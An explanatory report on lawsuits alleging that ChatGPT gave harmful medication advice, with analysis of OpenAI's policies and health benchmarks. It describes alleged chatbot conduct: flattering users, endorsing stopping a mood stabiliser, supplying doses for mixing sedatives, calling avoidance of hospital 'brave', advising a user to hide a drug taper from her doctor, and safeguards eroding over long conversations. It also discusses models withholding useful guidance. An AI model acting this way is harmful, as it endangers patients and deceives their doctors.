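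Law firms interpreted the change differently. Hooper Lundy's *OpenAI Restricts Use of ChatGPT for Medical Advice* describes a new prohibition that separates AI-generated health information from clinical guidance. Baker Donelson's *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies* treats the change mainly as an attempt to limit liability, since people could still ask ChatGPT for medical advice and get an answer. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* likewise describes AI companies' disclaimers as a way to shift the burden to users.

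Baker Donelson's reading fits the facts better. If the policy had really restricted medical advice, ChatGPT's answers would have changed. The clause also fits a patient's situation poorly, because it forbids the "provision" of advice, and a man asking about his own tablets is receiving advice, which ChatGPT provides if anyone does. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT will still offer medical and legal advice* points to another difficulty with seeing the revision as a restriction, since OpenAI had promoted GPT-5 for health questions in August, less than three months earlier.

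The two documents also use different criteria: the usage policies restrict tailored advice, while the Model Spec restricts definitive advice. "Because you take valproate, doctors would normally start lamotrigine lower" is tailored to the user but leaves the decision open. A model that gave this answer could comply fully with the Model Spec while helping the user do something the usage policies appear to forbid.

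OpenAI's terms of use are its contract with users. The consumer terms that took effect on 11 December 2024 warned that answers might be inaccurate and that users should not rely on them "as a substitute for professional advice". They also capped OpenAI's liability at the greater of $100 and what the user had paid for the service in the previous 12 months. For a Plus subscriber paying $20 a month, the cap would be at most $240.

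OpenAI may rely on these terms against Rosenthal, and the warning could help it argue that he shares the blame. The cap is less likely to hold up, because California's Civil Code does not let a contract exempt a party from responsibility for breaking the law, and Rosenthal's central claim is that OpenAI violated the state's licensing law. The October clause is of little use to OpenAI if the exchanges took place before October 29.

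### The argument over refusal and tailored advice

OpenAI's case for answering medical questions starts with the user's freedom. *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI's introduction to the February edition, argues that AI should let people explore and debate "without arbitrary restrictions". The Model Spec itself says that OpenAI puts as many instructions as possible at the lowest level of authority to avoid being paternalistic. The October edition adds a commitment that people should have easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information.

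A man who has just taken ibuprofen with lithium needs to know that the combination can be dangerous. If a chatbot only tells him to see a doctor, he won't learn the one fact that would make him hurry. People may also have no doctor to ask. Pain News Network's *Lawsuit Claims ChatGPT's 'Unlicensed Practice of Medicine' Led to Teen's Death* is critical of ChatGPT's medical advice, but it argues that poor access to care pushes patients towards less reliable sources, and that they used to turn to friends or Reddit. It cites an OpenAI estimate that 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT about health care. If ChatGPT refused to answer them, many would go back to forums.

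Critics reply that informing people and advising them are hard to keep apart in a long, personal conversation. Tech Justice Law's complaint, *Scott Winters v. OpenAI, Inc*, alleges that ChatGPT clearly recommended consulting a healthcare provider in October 2024, but gave fewer disclaimers as the conversations grew longer. In February 2025, it allegedly offered to help with a treatment plan that included medications tailored to the user's symptoms. If so, the offer to move from information to treatment is harder to defend as respect for a user's freedom, because the user had not asked for it.

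Sam Nelson's parents also object to the principle. According to PPC Land's *Parents sue OpenAI after ChatGPT drug advice killed their son*, they criticize an earlier edition of the Model Spec that directed the model to "inform - not influence" on subjects including drug use. In the same edition, OpenAI conceded that information alone may influence people. Bloomberg Law reports that the parents also allege that ChatGPT gave personally tailored medical advice, contrary to OpenAI's own safety metrics. So they argue both that the rules were too permissive and that the model broke them, which are compatible claims but call for different remedies.

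OpenAI kept some of that idea in the February 2025 edition, where it tells the model to support a user's explorations without trying to influence the conclusions. In a conversation about lithium, this could lead the model to give a neutral list of reasons to stop and reasons to continue, with relapse as one item among many. OpenAI's rules do not require such neutrality, since OpenAI also tells the model in the same edition to emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support on factual questions, such as the risk of relapse. The patient still decides whether to accept that risk.

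EMARKETER's *New ChatGPT medical advice lawsuit tests limits of AI health disclaimers* proposes that disclaimers stay visible throughout health conversations and that companies train models to be overly cautious about symptoms, doses and emergencies. Permanent disclaimers would be cheap and would address the fading warnings that Winters describes, but users may stop noticing them, and they wouldn't correct a wrong dose. Training models to be overly cautious could harm patients in cases such as a new rash on lamotrigine, where the cautious-sounding answer is wrong.

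A better default would be to vary the caution with the decision at stake. The model can explain freely and in detail how a drug works. When a user is about to change a dose or stop a treatment, it should give the main danger first, avoid endorsing the change, and suggest a specific next step, such as calling a pharmacist today, before adding further detail. This is close to what the Model Spec already required in 2025. If ChatGPT approved of Rosenthal's decision to stop his mood stabiliser, OpenAI needed to make the model follow the existing rule, not write a stricter one.

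### How the rules read now

OpenAI has continued to revise the Model Spec since Rosenthal's reported hospital stay. On 18 December 2025, OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) announced principles for users aged 13 to 17, which would not have applied to Rosenthal.

In March 2026, OpenAI described the Model Spec as a small set of hard rules, at the root and system levels, with a larger set of defaults below them. The ban on definitive medical advice, which was at the developer level in October 2025, counts as a default under that description, even though ChatGPT's users cannot override it. OpenAI also listed avoiding sycophancy among the defaults. It said the Model Spec commits it to optimising answers for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit the user. Rosenthal's lawyers allege that the company did the opposite in 2025.

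The usage policies now also depend partly on the Model Spec. OpenAI can change the Model Spec separately and without directly notifying users, according to *Model Spec Incorporation by Reference*, a page from ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms. Business customers get a warning similar to the one in the consumer terms. ConductAtlas' *Output Accuracy Disclaimer and No Professional Advice* summarises the business warning as advice not to rely on the output for medical decisions without consulting a qualified professional.

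OpenAI moved further into health care in January 2026, when it launched ChatGPT Health "to support, not replace, medical care". The Winters complaint quotes those words against the company.

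## How well ChatGPT handled health questions in tests

Rosenthal's chats are not public, so tests are the best available evidence of how ChatGPT probably answered questions like his. OpenAI published a detailed health test in May 2025, the month before he began using the chatbot, and outside researchers have since run many more. Most of these tests score a single answer to one question, and answering one question is much easier than advising the same person for months.

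### How HealthBench scores an answer

OpenAI's HealthBench test contains 5,000 realistic health conversations in 49 languages. OpenAI built it with 262 doctors from 60 countries, The Decoder reported. Each conversation ends with a message from the user, and the model being tested writes the reply.

For each conversation, doctors wrote a list of things a good reply should include or avoid. The lists contain 48,562 criteria in total, with a median of 11 per conversation, according to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which compares HealthBench with a Chinese medical test. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and another model, GPT-4.1, checks which ones the reply meets. The score is the reply's total divided by the most points it could have earned.

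Suppose a user writes, "I stopped my lithium last week and feel great. Should I stay off it?" Answer A congratulates him on a good decision but is otherwise fairly thorough. Answer B just tells him, in plain words, to call his prescriber before he decides. With invented criteria, the scoring would look like this:

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that relapse is common after stopping | +8 | 0 | 0 |
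| Urges him to contact his prescriber | +7 | 7 | 7 |
| Asks how he stopped | +5 | 5 | 0 |
| Lists early signs of relapse | +5 | 5 | 0 |
| Uses plain language | +3 | 3 | 3 |
| Acknowledges that he feels well | +2 | 2 | 0 |
| Endorses stopping | −9 | −9 | 0 |
| Total out of 30 | | 13 (43%) | 10 (33%) |

Answer A scores best, although it is the one that encourages him to stay off lithium. Points for good advice can offset the penalty for dangerous advice, and raising that penalty to the maximum of 10 would only lower A's score to 40%.

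OpenAI's models improved quickly on the test. The scores for GPT-4o and o3 come from an OpenAI chart. For GPT-5 Thinking, the slower reasoning version of GPT-5, the score on the full test comes from the tracker AI Stats, and the score on the hard questions comes from OpenAI.

| Model | All 5,000 conversations | 1,000 hard conversations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.0% | 0.0% |
| o3 | 59.8% | 31.6% |
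| GPT-5 Thinking | 67% | 46.2% |

GPT-4o could have scored zero even if some of its answers were useful, because penalties can cancel out the points a model earns. On another part of HealthBench, which uses only criteria that at least two doctors had validated, GPT-4o scored 88.7% and o3 scored 92.8%. The scores are useful for ranking models, but none of them measures the share of answers that were safe.

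The fast version of GPT-5, which answered many everyday questions in ChatGPT, scored 25.5% on the hard conversations, far better than GPT-4o but worse than o3. A subscriber who chose o3 in July 2025 may therefore have received better medical advice than someone who used the fast version of GPT-5 in September.

The ranking could help Rosenthal's lawyers because OpenAI knew by June 2025 that o3 scored almost twice as high as GPT-4o on health questions, yet kept GPT-4o as the default. OpenAI could reply that o3 was slower and that people who wanted it could pay for it.

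### Why a good average can hide a dangerous answer

A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so HealthBench also measures reliability by having the model answer a question several times and counting only the lowest score. Leading models scored about a third lower on this measure, according to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). The survey also found them unreliable at handling emergencies and asking for missing information.

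For example, a model might score 70% on 19 of every 20 tries and give a dangerous answer, which scores zero, on the other. Its average would be 66.5%, about the same as GPT-5 Thinking's. But about 40% of people who asked it ten such questions would get at least one dangerous answer (1 − 0.95^10), so its expected worst score in ten tries would be about 42% (0.60 × 70%).

Real models also vary in harmless ways, such as leaving out a minor detail, so a fall of a third doesn't show how often they are dangerous. The calculation treats each try as independent, but in a single conversation one mistake can lead to others.

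Doctors do not always agree on what a good answer is. OpenAI checked HealthBench's automatic grading against doctors' judgements, but *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) found that 94.1% of the cases had been graded by only two doctors each, so there was no majority when they disagreed.

*Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025) measured danger more directly. Doctors judged four chatbots' answers to 222 questions from patients and rated about 13% of GPT-4o's answers unsafe. The questions were about primary care, so the rate for psychiatric drugs could be higher or lower. Even so, someone who regularly asked GPT-4o for medical advice in the summer of 2025 would probably have received some unsafe answers.

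### OpenAI's figures on psychosis and mania

HealthBench covers health in general, but OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) gave figures on users closer to Rosenthal's situation. It estimated that about 0.07% of weekly users, and 0.01% of messages, showed possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.07% would be about 560,000 people a week.

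To make the estimate, OpenAI wrote detailed descriptions of such conversations, had outside clinicians review them and searched ChatGPT traffic for matches. The company warned that the figures could change materially as its methods improved, because rare events are hard to count. Suppose one message in 10,000 shows real signs of an emergency, and a detector is right 99% of the time. Among a million messages, it would find 99 of the 100 real cases but also flag about 10,000 harmless ones. OpenAI did not give its detector's error rates in the announcement, so the true figure could be well above or below 0.07%. The estimate also doesn't show whether ChatGPT caused or worsened anyone's symptoms.

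OpenAI also reported that an update on 3 October had made GPT-5 much better at answering these users. It measured the improvement in three ways:

| What OpenAI measured | Models compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | August and October GPT-5 | 65% fewer poor answers |
| Over 1,000 difficult test conversations, graded automatically | August and October GPT-5 | Acceptable answers rose from 27% to 92% |
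| 677 answers, rated by clinicians | GPT-4o and October GPT-5 | 39% fewer poor answers |

The rise from 27% to 92% is the most striking result but the least informative about ordinary use. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company built the test around cases its existing models handled badly. The August version was therefore bound to score low, and almost any change in behaviour would have looked like progress. The clinicians' ratings are more convincing because the raters had relevant training, although they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

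The low August score still matters for Rosenthal if he showed signs of mania between early August and early October. The default model then was a version of GPT-5 that OpenAI later found answered most of its difficult test cases badly. The company has pointed out that it had no such test when it released that version.

The October update did not make the model more accurate about facts. On a general-knowledge quiz in the addendum, the share of wrong answers rose slightly, from 49% to 52%. OpenAI's claim of over 95% reliability in long conversations is also narrow, since the test it illustrated involved users asking for instructions for suicide or self-harm.

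### Disappearing disclaimers

By 2025, chatbots had largely stopped reminding users that they were not doctors. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, asked models from five companies 500 common patient questions, three times each. The share of answers with a medical disclaimer fell from 26.3% for the one model from 2022 to 0.97% for the models from 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 gave no disclaimers.

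Disclaimers became much less common in answers to mental health questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the 2022 model, included one in 80.7% of those answers, and GPT-4 in 43.7%. The rate for questions about drug safety and interactions could barely fall, because GPT-3.5 Turbo had included a disclaimer in only 0.3% of its answers to them.

The researchers counted only explicit statements that the model was not a medical professional. They did not count "I suggest you consult your physician", which would have satisfied the disclaimer part of OpenAI's rule on medical advice. They also used the services that companies sell to developers, not ChatGPT itself.

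The study makes it quite plausible that ChatGPT discussed Rosenthal's drugs without mentioning that it was not a doctor. It gives much less support to a claim that ChatGPT failed to suggest he see a doctor.

### What happens when ordinary people ask

A chatbot that can answer health questions correctly can still fail to help if the user leaves out important facts or misunderstands its reply. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which Oxford researchers tested this with nearly 1,300 people. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a young man getting a severe headache after a night out. Each participant had to work out what might be wrong and what to do about it. Some used a chatbot, while a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

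The models were GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+. According to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, they identified the condition about 95% of the time and the right action 56% of the time when given the scenarios directly. When people described the scenarios to them in conversation, those figures fell to under 35% and about 44%. Chatbot users chose the right action no more often than the control group. A later revision of *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs* (2024) adds that chatbot users were worse than the control group at identifying the condition.

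Participants often did not know which details mattered, and small changes in wording produced very different answers. The chatbots also mixed good and bad suggestions, which participants struggled to tell apart. The same problems could easily arise with psychiatric drugs. A man asking about lithium's side effects may not think to mention the ibuprofen he takes for his back, and the chatbot may not prompt him to.

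OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) reported OpenAI's reply that the study had used an older version of ChatGPT and that the company had since fixed some of the problems. That is a reasonable answer for someone deciding whether to use ChatGPT today, but a poor one in Rosenthal's case, because GPT-4o was the default model when he started.

However, the participants were playing patients and were not ill themselves. Real patients know their symptoms better than volunteers who have just read about them, but they also have more at stake and may be looking for a particular answer.

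### Missed emergencies in ChatGPT Health

ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, lets users upload medical records and connect fitness apps, according to Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026). Rosenthal could not have used it in 2025, but tests of it show how OpenAI's health advice performed after further development.

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT Health on 60 short case descriptions written for the study, each presented in 16 versions. The versions differed in the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether a friend or relative had played down the symptoms. For each of the 960 messages, ChatGPT Health had to recommend staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or going to an emergency department.

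Newspapers reported the finding that ChatGPT Health missed 52% of emergencies. The figure is accurate, but it comes from only 64 answers about two conditions, worsening asthma and a dangerous complication of diabetes. ChatGPT Health missed the emergency in 33 of those answers, 28 of them about asthma. In a separate check on strokes, severe allergic reactions and two other classic emergencies, it missed none in 128 answers.

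Another result is more relevant to psychiatric patients. When a friend or relative played down the symptoms in a borderline case, ChatGPT Health changed its advice in 13.3% of answers, compared with 3.3% without the comment. About half of the changes were towards less urgent care, and most stayed within what doctors considered acceptable. The effect was modest, but the reassurance appeared only once and came from someone other than the user. A user who repeatedly insists that he feels fine might have a larger influence.

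The banner directing people to a suicide hotline was also unreliable, appearing for only 4 of 14 case descriptions involving suicidal thoughts. It appeared every time for a man who had thought about taking a lot of pills, but never after the researchers added normal blood test results to his message. The irrelevant medical detail had apparently kept the system from detecting the danger.

OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study's design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". The researchers had told ChatGPT Health to pick one of four letters, even if it would normally have asked a question first.

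The objection has some merit. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested other models in different formats. In their own version of the asthma case, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 answers when it had to choose a letter, but in all 25 when it could write freely. They then gave six models the original study's four emergency descriptions. The models missed 17% in the original format and 50% when they answered patient-style messages in free text. In every free-text miss, the model recommended same-day care, which counted as not urgent enough.

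The true rate of missed emergencies is therefore uncertain, but ordinary conversation does not reliably produce better answers, despite what OpenAI implied in its reply. Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test ChatGPT Health itself because it was unavailable in their region.

### Tests on psychiatric illness and medication

Chatbots are fairly good at recognising a psychiatric emergency when one message contains all the facts. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) tested models including GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 on 112 cases. The chatbots gave advice that was not urgent enough in 23 of 415 emergency trials (5.5%), and in all 23 they still recommended care within 48 hours. Overall, nearly all their mistakes were on the side of too much caution.

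In the cases they missed, the chatbots often recognized severe deterioration but held back because there was no suicidal intent or violence. This could matter for mania, because someone in its early stages may have neither. The messages were also unusually informative, with a median length of 564 words. A quarter came from someone else, such as a relative, and a man becoming manic is unlikely to write a balanced account of his own symptoms.

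ChatGPT did worse when users' messages reflected psychotic beliefs. *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, a study in *JAMA Psychiatry*, tested three versions, including GPT-5 and the free product. All three had high rates of inappropriate or only partly appropriate answers, though GPT-5 did better than the free version. The researchers wrote that the rates would be "unacceptable in a clinical or public health context", Psychiatric News reported.

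Tests on psychiatric drugs are fewer and mostly concern facts or side effects. Georgia Tech researchers tested nine models, including GPT-4o, on Reddit users' questions about reactions to their medication. The models matched psychiatrists' tone more closely than their practical advice. In December 2025, *Inconsistent MAOI Dietary Guidance From Major AI Chatbots* examined what GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and three rival chatbots told people taking MAOIs, an older class of antidepressant. These drugs can cause a dangerous rise in blood pressure when combined with certain foods. The chatbots' advice was inconsistent, even though lists of those foods have existed for decades.

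One test deals directly with stopping a psychiatric drug. In *IatroBench* (2026), a user has taken alprazolam, a sedative for panic disorder, three times a day for three years. His psychiatrist has retired, his GP won't prescribe it, and he has ten days of pills left. He asks for a schedule to taper off. Every answer from the models warned that stopping suddenly at that dose is dangerous and said that a ten-day taper was unsafe or had no good evidence behind it.

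*IatroBench* raises the concern that chatbots can also cause harm by withholding guidance. All five models the researchers could compare gave more useful guidance when the person asking appeared to be a doctor. A vague instruction to see a professional does little to help someone about to run out of alprazolam. Rosenthal, by contrast, alleges that ChatGPT was too willing to go along with him.

The patient in *IatroBench* knows the risk and wants to stop safely. The user in *TAF-MED* (2026) is closer to the man in Rosenthal's complaint because he has said he intends to treat himself. *TAF-MED* tested whether eight models would keep to safe limits over several messages as the user kept asking plausible questions about his plan. Answers that were safe at first became usable instructions later in the conversation, without the user needing a trick or a clever argument.

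This is probably the most relevant test for the alleged exchanges, and it suggests that many of the other tests score models too highly. A test that stops after one reply would record the initial refusal and give the model full marks. But the researchers ran this test in 2026, so its results cannot show how often GPT-4o or the original GPT-5 would have given in after refusing.

### Results for newer models

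OpenAI's recent models do much better, at least on its own tests. In April 2026 it introduced HealthBench Professional, a harder version aimed at doctors' work. According to Becker's *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*, GPT-5.4 scored 48.1, or 59.0 in a version of ChatGPT for clinicians. Doctors who wrote their own answers with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, which rewards answers that cover many points, while busy doctors tend to write short ones.

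The criteria appear mostly sound. *Position* (2026), which criticises medical AI research for neglecting whether patients get better, checked them against clinical guidelines. Guidelines supported 881 of the 985 medical criteria and contradicted 28.

In June 2026, OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* reported that doctors had rated answers from GPT-5.5 Instant, which was available to free users, above answers written by other doctors. The model also missed fewer warning signs and asked for missing information more often. OpenAI also reported that the share of answers in real health conversations that its monitors flagged for a possible factual problem had fallen by 71% in two months. It did not give the share before or after the fall, so the figure does not show how common flagged answers were.

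There is less outside evidence on GPT-5.5, but it broadly agrees. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* found that GPT-5.5's advice was not urgent enough in 7 of 150 answers to questions about breathing problems. Four of the 50 high-risk answers contained a major safety error. GPT-5.5 did better than rival models from Google and xAI, but an 8% error rate in serious cases is still high for a product that so many people consult.

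These results provide little evidence of what ChatGPT told Rosenthal in 2025. They weaken any argument that safer answers were technically impossible, but his lawyers would need to show that OpenAI could have made ChatGPT give safer answers at the time.

### What the tests predict for a long exchange about medication

The tests suggest that ChatGPT probably gave Rosenthal a reasonable answer if he asked a general question about a class of drugs. Mistakes were more likely if the right answer depended on facts he had not mentioned, as it often does with doses and interactions. The Oxford trial is relevant here because its participants left out important details even though they had just read them.

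How ChatGPT was likely to respond to his decision to stop the mood stabiliser depends more on the conversation than on its medical knowledge. Most of the models in these tests would probably have advised him to talk to his doctor if he had asked once, in neutral terms. But he reportedly used the chatbot heavily and had an opinion of his own, and he may have returned to the subject many times. *TAF-MED* suggests that models become less cautious under those conditions, and OpenAI's figures suggest that the models available before October 2025 performed particularly poorly when a user showed signs of mania.

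No published test comes close to reproducing all of this. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* argues that risk to mental health builds over days or weeks of chatbot use, through lost sleep and growing isolation as well as bad advice, and that researchers should study whole conversations. Existing tests mostly start with a blank memory and finish within minutes. They also grade only the chatbot's replies, so they can't show whether an endorsement would have led someone to throw away his tablets.

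A better test could use simulated patients who talk to ChatGPT over several weeks, with its memory switched on. Doctors would grade both the worst answer each patient received and the average. The team behind the ChatGPT Health study plans to examine medication safety next, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026).

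## Other lawsuits over ChatGPT's medication advice

At least three other suits against OpenAI involve advice about drugs or treatment, and all three are better documented than Rosenthal's. Sam Nelson's parents say ChatGPT advised him on mixing drugs before he died of an overdose at 19. Scott Winters, the former pastor, says its advice kept him at home in a recliner before blood clots in his lungs nearly killed him. The parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer with epilepsy, say it planned how she would stop taking lamotrigine, her anti-seizure drug.

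Tech Justice Law helped draft the complaint for Winters, which reproduces many of his chats. PPC Land describes the Nelson complaint in detail, and EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) summarises the Wan complaint. No court is known to have tested the allegations in any of these cases.

| | Rosenthal | Nelson | Winters | Wan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
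| Suit filed | Exact date unknown; first reports October 2026 | 12 May 2026 | 22 July 2026 | 27 October 2026 |
| Dates of chats | From June 2025; dates of medical chats unknown | Drug questions from January 2024 to 31 May 2025 | June 2024 to July 2025 | From 2023; taper from 16 January 2026 |
| Model | Unknown | GPT-4o for the disputed advice | GPT-4o | GPT-4o for the taper |
| Alleged advice | Choosing drugs, doses, interactions; support for stopping a mood stabiliser | Combining recreational drugs, with doses | A diagnosis, home treatment and drug choices; staying away from hospital | Cutting lamotrigine from 400 mg a day to zero; hiding this from her doctor |
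| Warnings ChatGPT gave | Unknown | Refusals in early 2024; later warnings about some combinations, including on the last night | Advice to see a healthcare provider in October 2024; passing mentions of one in June 2025 | Unknown |
| Alleged harm | Worsening mental health and weeks in hospital | Fatal overdose | Massive pulmonary embolism | Death from epilepsy |
| OpenAI's response | Unknown | Earlier version, no longer available; not a substitute for care | "Not a doctor"; not the whole story behind medical decisions | Older version, no longer available |

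### Drug combinations before an overdose

In January 2024, Nelson began asking ChatGPT how to combine drugs safely. It refused at first, including in a 9 April exchange cited in the complaint. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May, and Nelson's parents allege that the new model answered questions the old one had refused. By December it was listing the pros and cons of using one drug to come down from another. In May 2025 it allegedly used his weight to calculate how much cough syrup would get him high. According to Bloomberg Law, the complaint alleges that ChatGPT "assisted him to choose his next drug". One of Rosenthal's allegations is similar, although Nelson was choosing drugs for recreation.

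In the early hours of 31 May 2025, Nelson had been drinking and had taken a large dose of kratom, a plant product that acts partly on the same receptors as opioids. He felt sick and asked ChatGPT whether Xanax, a sedative, would help. Dupré reported in *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT Medical Advice That Allegedly Killed College Student* that ChatGPT said the mix could be risky but gave him doses anyway, and suggested he could add Benadryl, a sedating antihistamine. According to Dataconomy (2026), ChatGPT had warned him in an earlier conversation against taking Benadryl's active ingredient with cocaine and alcohol. Gizmodo reported that a toxicology report found that a mix of alcohol, Xanax and kratom had probably killed him by stopping his breathing.

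One of the family's lawyers said that ChatGPT recommended the drugs "without offering even the most basic warning that the mix could be fatal". The chats seem to contradict him. According to PPC Land, ChatGPT had written earlier in the same conversation that combining sedatives to reach a drowsy, nodding state is "how people stop breathing". It later called 0.25 to 0.5 mg of Xanax one of Nelson's "best moves right now". The lawyer could answer that the warning was about getting high and that ChatGPT did not repeat it when Nelson asked about nausea. Even so, the earlier warning may hurt OpenAI more than no warning would, because it suggests that the model had the relevant information and recommended the drug anyway.

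The dose would have looked normal, since the usual starting dose for anxiety on the US label is 0.25 to 0.5 mg. The danger came from combining it with what Nelson had already taken. He told ChatGPT about the kratom, but press accounts do not make clear whether he also told it about the alcohol.

As Nelson's symptoms worsened, ChatGPT offered to "troubleshoot further" and did not suggest medical help. His parents want the court to make OpenAI end conversations automatically during medical crises. That would have prevented the offer, but telling Nelson or someone near him to call 911 would have been much more useful than ending the chat.

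### Treatment at home before a pulmonary embolism

Winters first used ChatGPT for everyday questions and Bible study. In October 2024, when he asked about numbness in his thigh, it listed possible causes and told him to consult a healthcare provider. By March 2025 it was telling him how much of two supplements to take in the morning, at midday and in the evening. His lawyers present a graph of his use over time and say the disclaimers disappeared as he came to rely on the chatbot.

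In June 2025 he began having dizzy spells, one of which forced him to stop mid-sermon. ChatGPT told him he had dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that regulate functions such as heart rate and blood pressure, and encouraged him to recover in his recliner. When he wrote that people at his church thought he was crazy for not going to hospital, it called his choice "incredibly brave". On 13 July, doctors found massive clots in both lungs.

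The complaint also describes advice on psychiatric drugs, which is closer to Rosenthal's allegations. ChatGPT told Winters when to take hydroxyzine, an antihistamine used for anxiety. On 22 June it recommended Lexapro over other antidepressants and promised they would find the right drug and dose together. It also approved taking Lexapro with nortriptyline, an older antidepressant, with little warning about side effects and no suggestion that he ask a pharmacist. Doctors sometimes prescribe the two together, but Lexapro can raise the level of nortriptyline in the blood, and the combination can cause a dangerous excess of serotonin. A prescriber would therefore want to know about the patient's heart and his other drugs first.

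These chats took place in the month Rosenthal started using ChatGPT, so Winters was probably using the same version of GPT-4o that answered Rosenthal's first questions. If the chats are authentic, that version recommended a specific antidepressant to an individual user. They do not show that such a recommendation hurt anyone, because Winters attributes his embolism to immobility and delayed care, not to the drugs.

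Hospital doctors concluded that the embolism developed because Rosenthal had moved so little, but they also thought smaller clots might have caused his earlier dizziness. If he already had clots in early June, the recliner did not start the problem, and ChatGPT's main contribution would have been to delay the diagnosis. OpenAI can also point out that emergency staff examined him after the sermon and told him he appeared stable. But his church and family urged him to get care, and he repeatedly asked ChatGPT whether it was sure he didn't need a doctor.

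Winters has medical notes about ChatGPT that were written long before he sued. Nobody has reported such notes in Rosenthal's case. One doctor rejected Winters's dysautonomia diagnosis as "self-diagnosed from the internet". His occupational therapists recorded that he had received "unreliable, inaccurate, and/or incomplete information from ChatGPT". These notes support his claim that he relied on the chatbot, since he had told hospital staff about it while they were treating him.

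### A taper hidden from a doctor

Wan's case is the closest to Rosenthal's, because she stopped taking a drug that a doctor had prescribed. The drug, lamotrigine, is also a mood stabiliser, but Wan took it for epilepsy, and nobody has reported which drug Rosenthal stopped. She worried that it affected her speech and wanted to speak more fluently in job interviews after Amazon told her it was eliminating her role. ChatGPT allegedly gave her a plan to cut her dose from 400 mg a day to zero in about 25 days.

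She died on or about 12 February 2026, roughly when the plan would have ended. The medical examiner gave the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. Her blood contained 0.64 micrograms of lamotrigine per millilitre, below the laboratory range of 3 to 14.

The taper lasted 25 days, and the minimum on lamotrigine's label is two weeks, with cuts of about half each week. An expert who only compared the schedule with the label might have approved it. The larger problem was that Wan was giving up protection against seizures without telling the doctor who could have decided whether that was safe or prescribed something else.

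Before an appointment on 29 January, ChatGPT allegedly advised her not to tell the doctor about the taper. She then declined a blood test that would have measured her lamotrigine level, and ChatGPT allegedly praised her for declining. Disclosing the taper or taking the test could have alerted the doctor two weeks before she died.

ChatGPT had reportedly encouraged secrecy before. *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication* (Dupré, 2026) describes an exchange about an antidepressant in which Wan asked whether they could cut the pills without telling her doctor. ChatGPT replied, "yes, you can absolutely do that", and called this a common "self-initiated dosage adjustment". Several medical professionals told The New York Times that they had never heard the term. Wan wrote in Chinese, so the English phrase is a translation and its oddness proves little, but translation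 is much less likely to explain ChatGPT's approval of secrecy.

OpenAI can still dispute the cause of her death. Uncontrolled seizures are a major risk factor for sudden death in epilepsy, and Wan began having them almost daily around 2021, while taking medication. Lack of sleep can also trigger seizures, and The Straits Times reported that she sometimes talked with ChatGPT for hours, late into the night. The low drug level supports her parents' account, but it cannot show that she would have lived if she had kept taking 400 mg.

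Wan's taper began five months after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default model, so some people kept using GPT-4o long after the change. Rosenthal could have done the same if he had a subscription.

### What the cases have in common

All three suits involve personal doses or dosing schedules, and Rosenthal likewise alleges that ChatGPT guided him on doses. The other similarities are less consistent across the cases.

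ChatGPT reportedly became less cautious with both Nelson and Winters, possibly for different reasons. Nelson's parents link the end of the refusals to the launch of GPT-4o, which would suggest that the change of model was the cause. Winters used GPT-4o throughout, but OpenAI updated it in January, March and April 2025, while his conversations were growing longer and his questions more personal. Any of these changes could have reduced the disclaimers. An expert could test this by putting his October 2024 question to the June 2025 version in an empty chat, with memory switched off. The long history would be the likelier cause if ChatGPT again advised seeing a healthcare provider, and the updates would be if it did not. No report describes ChatGPT becoming less cautious with Wan, and nothing is known about its warnings to Rosenthal.

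ChatGPT allegedly praised Winters for staying away from hospital and helped Wan hide her taper from a doctor she was still seeing. The alleged failure with Nelson was an omission, since ChatGPT didn't talk him out of care he was planning to seek. Rosenthal's reported allegation, that ChatGPT supported his decision to stop a prescribed drug, falls somewhere between these. Neither Turkish report says ChatGPT discouraged him from telling his doctor. A message doing so would make his case much more like Wan's.

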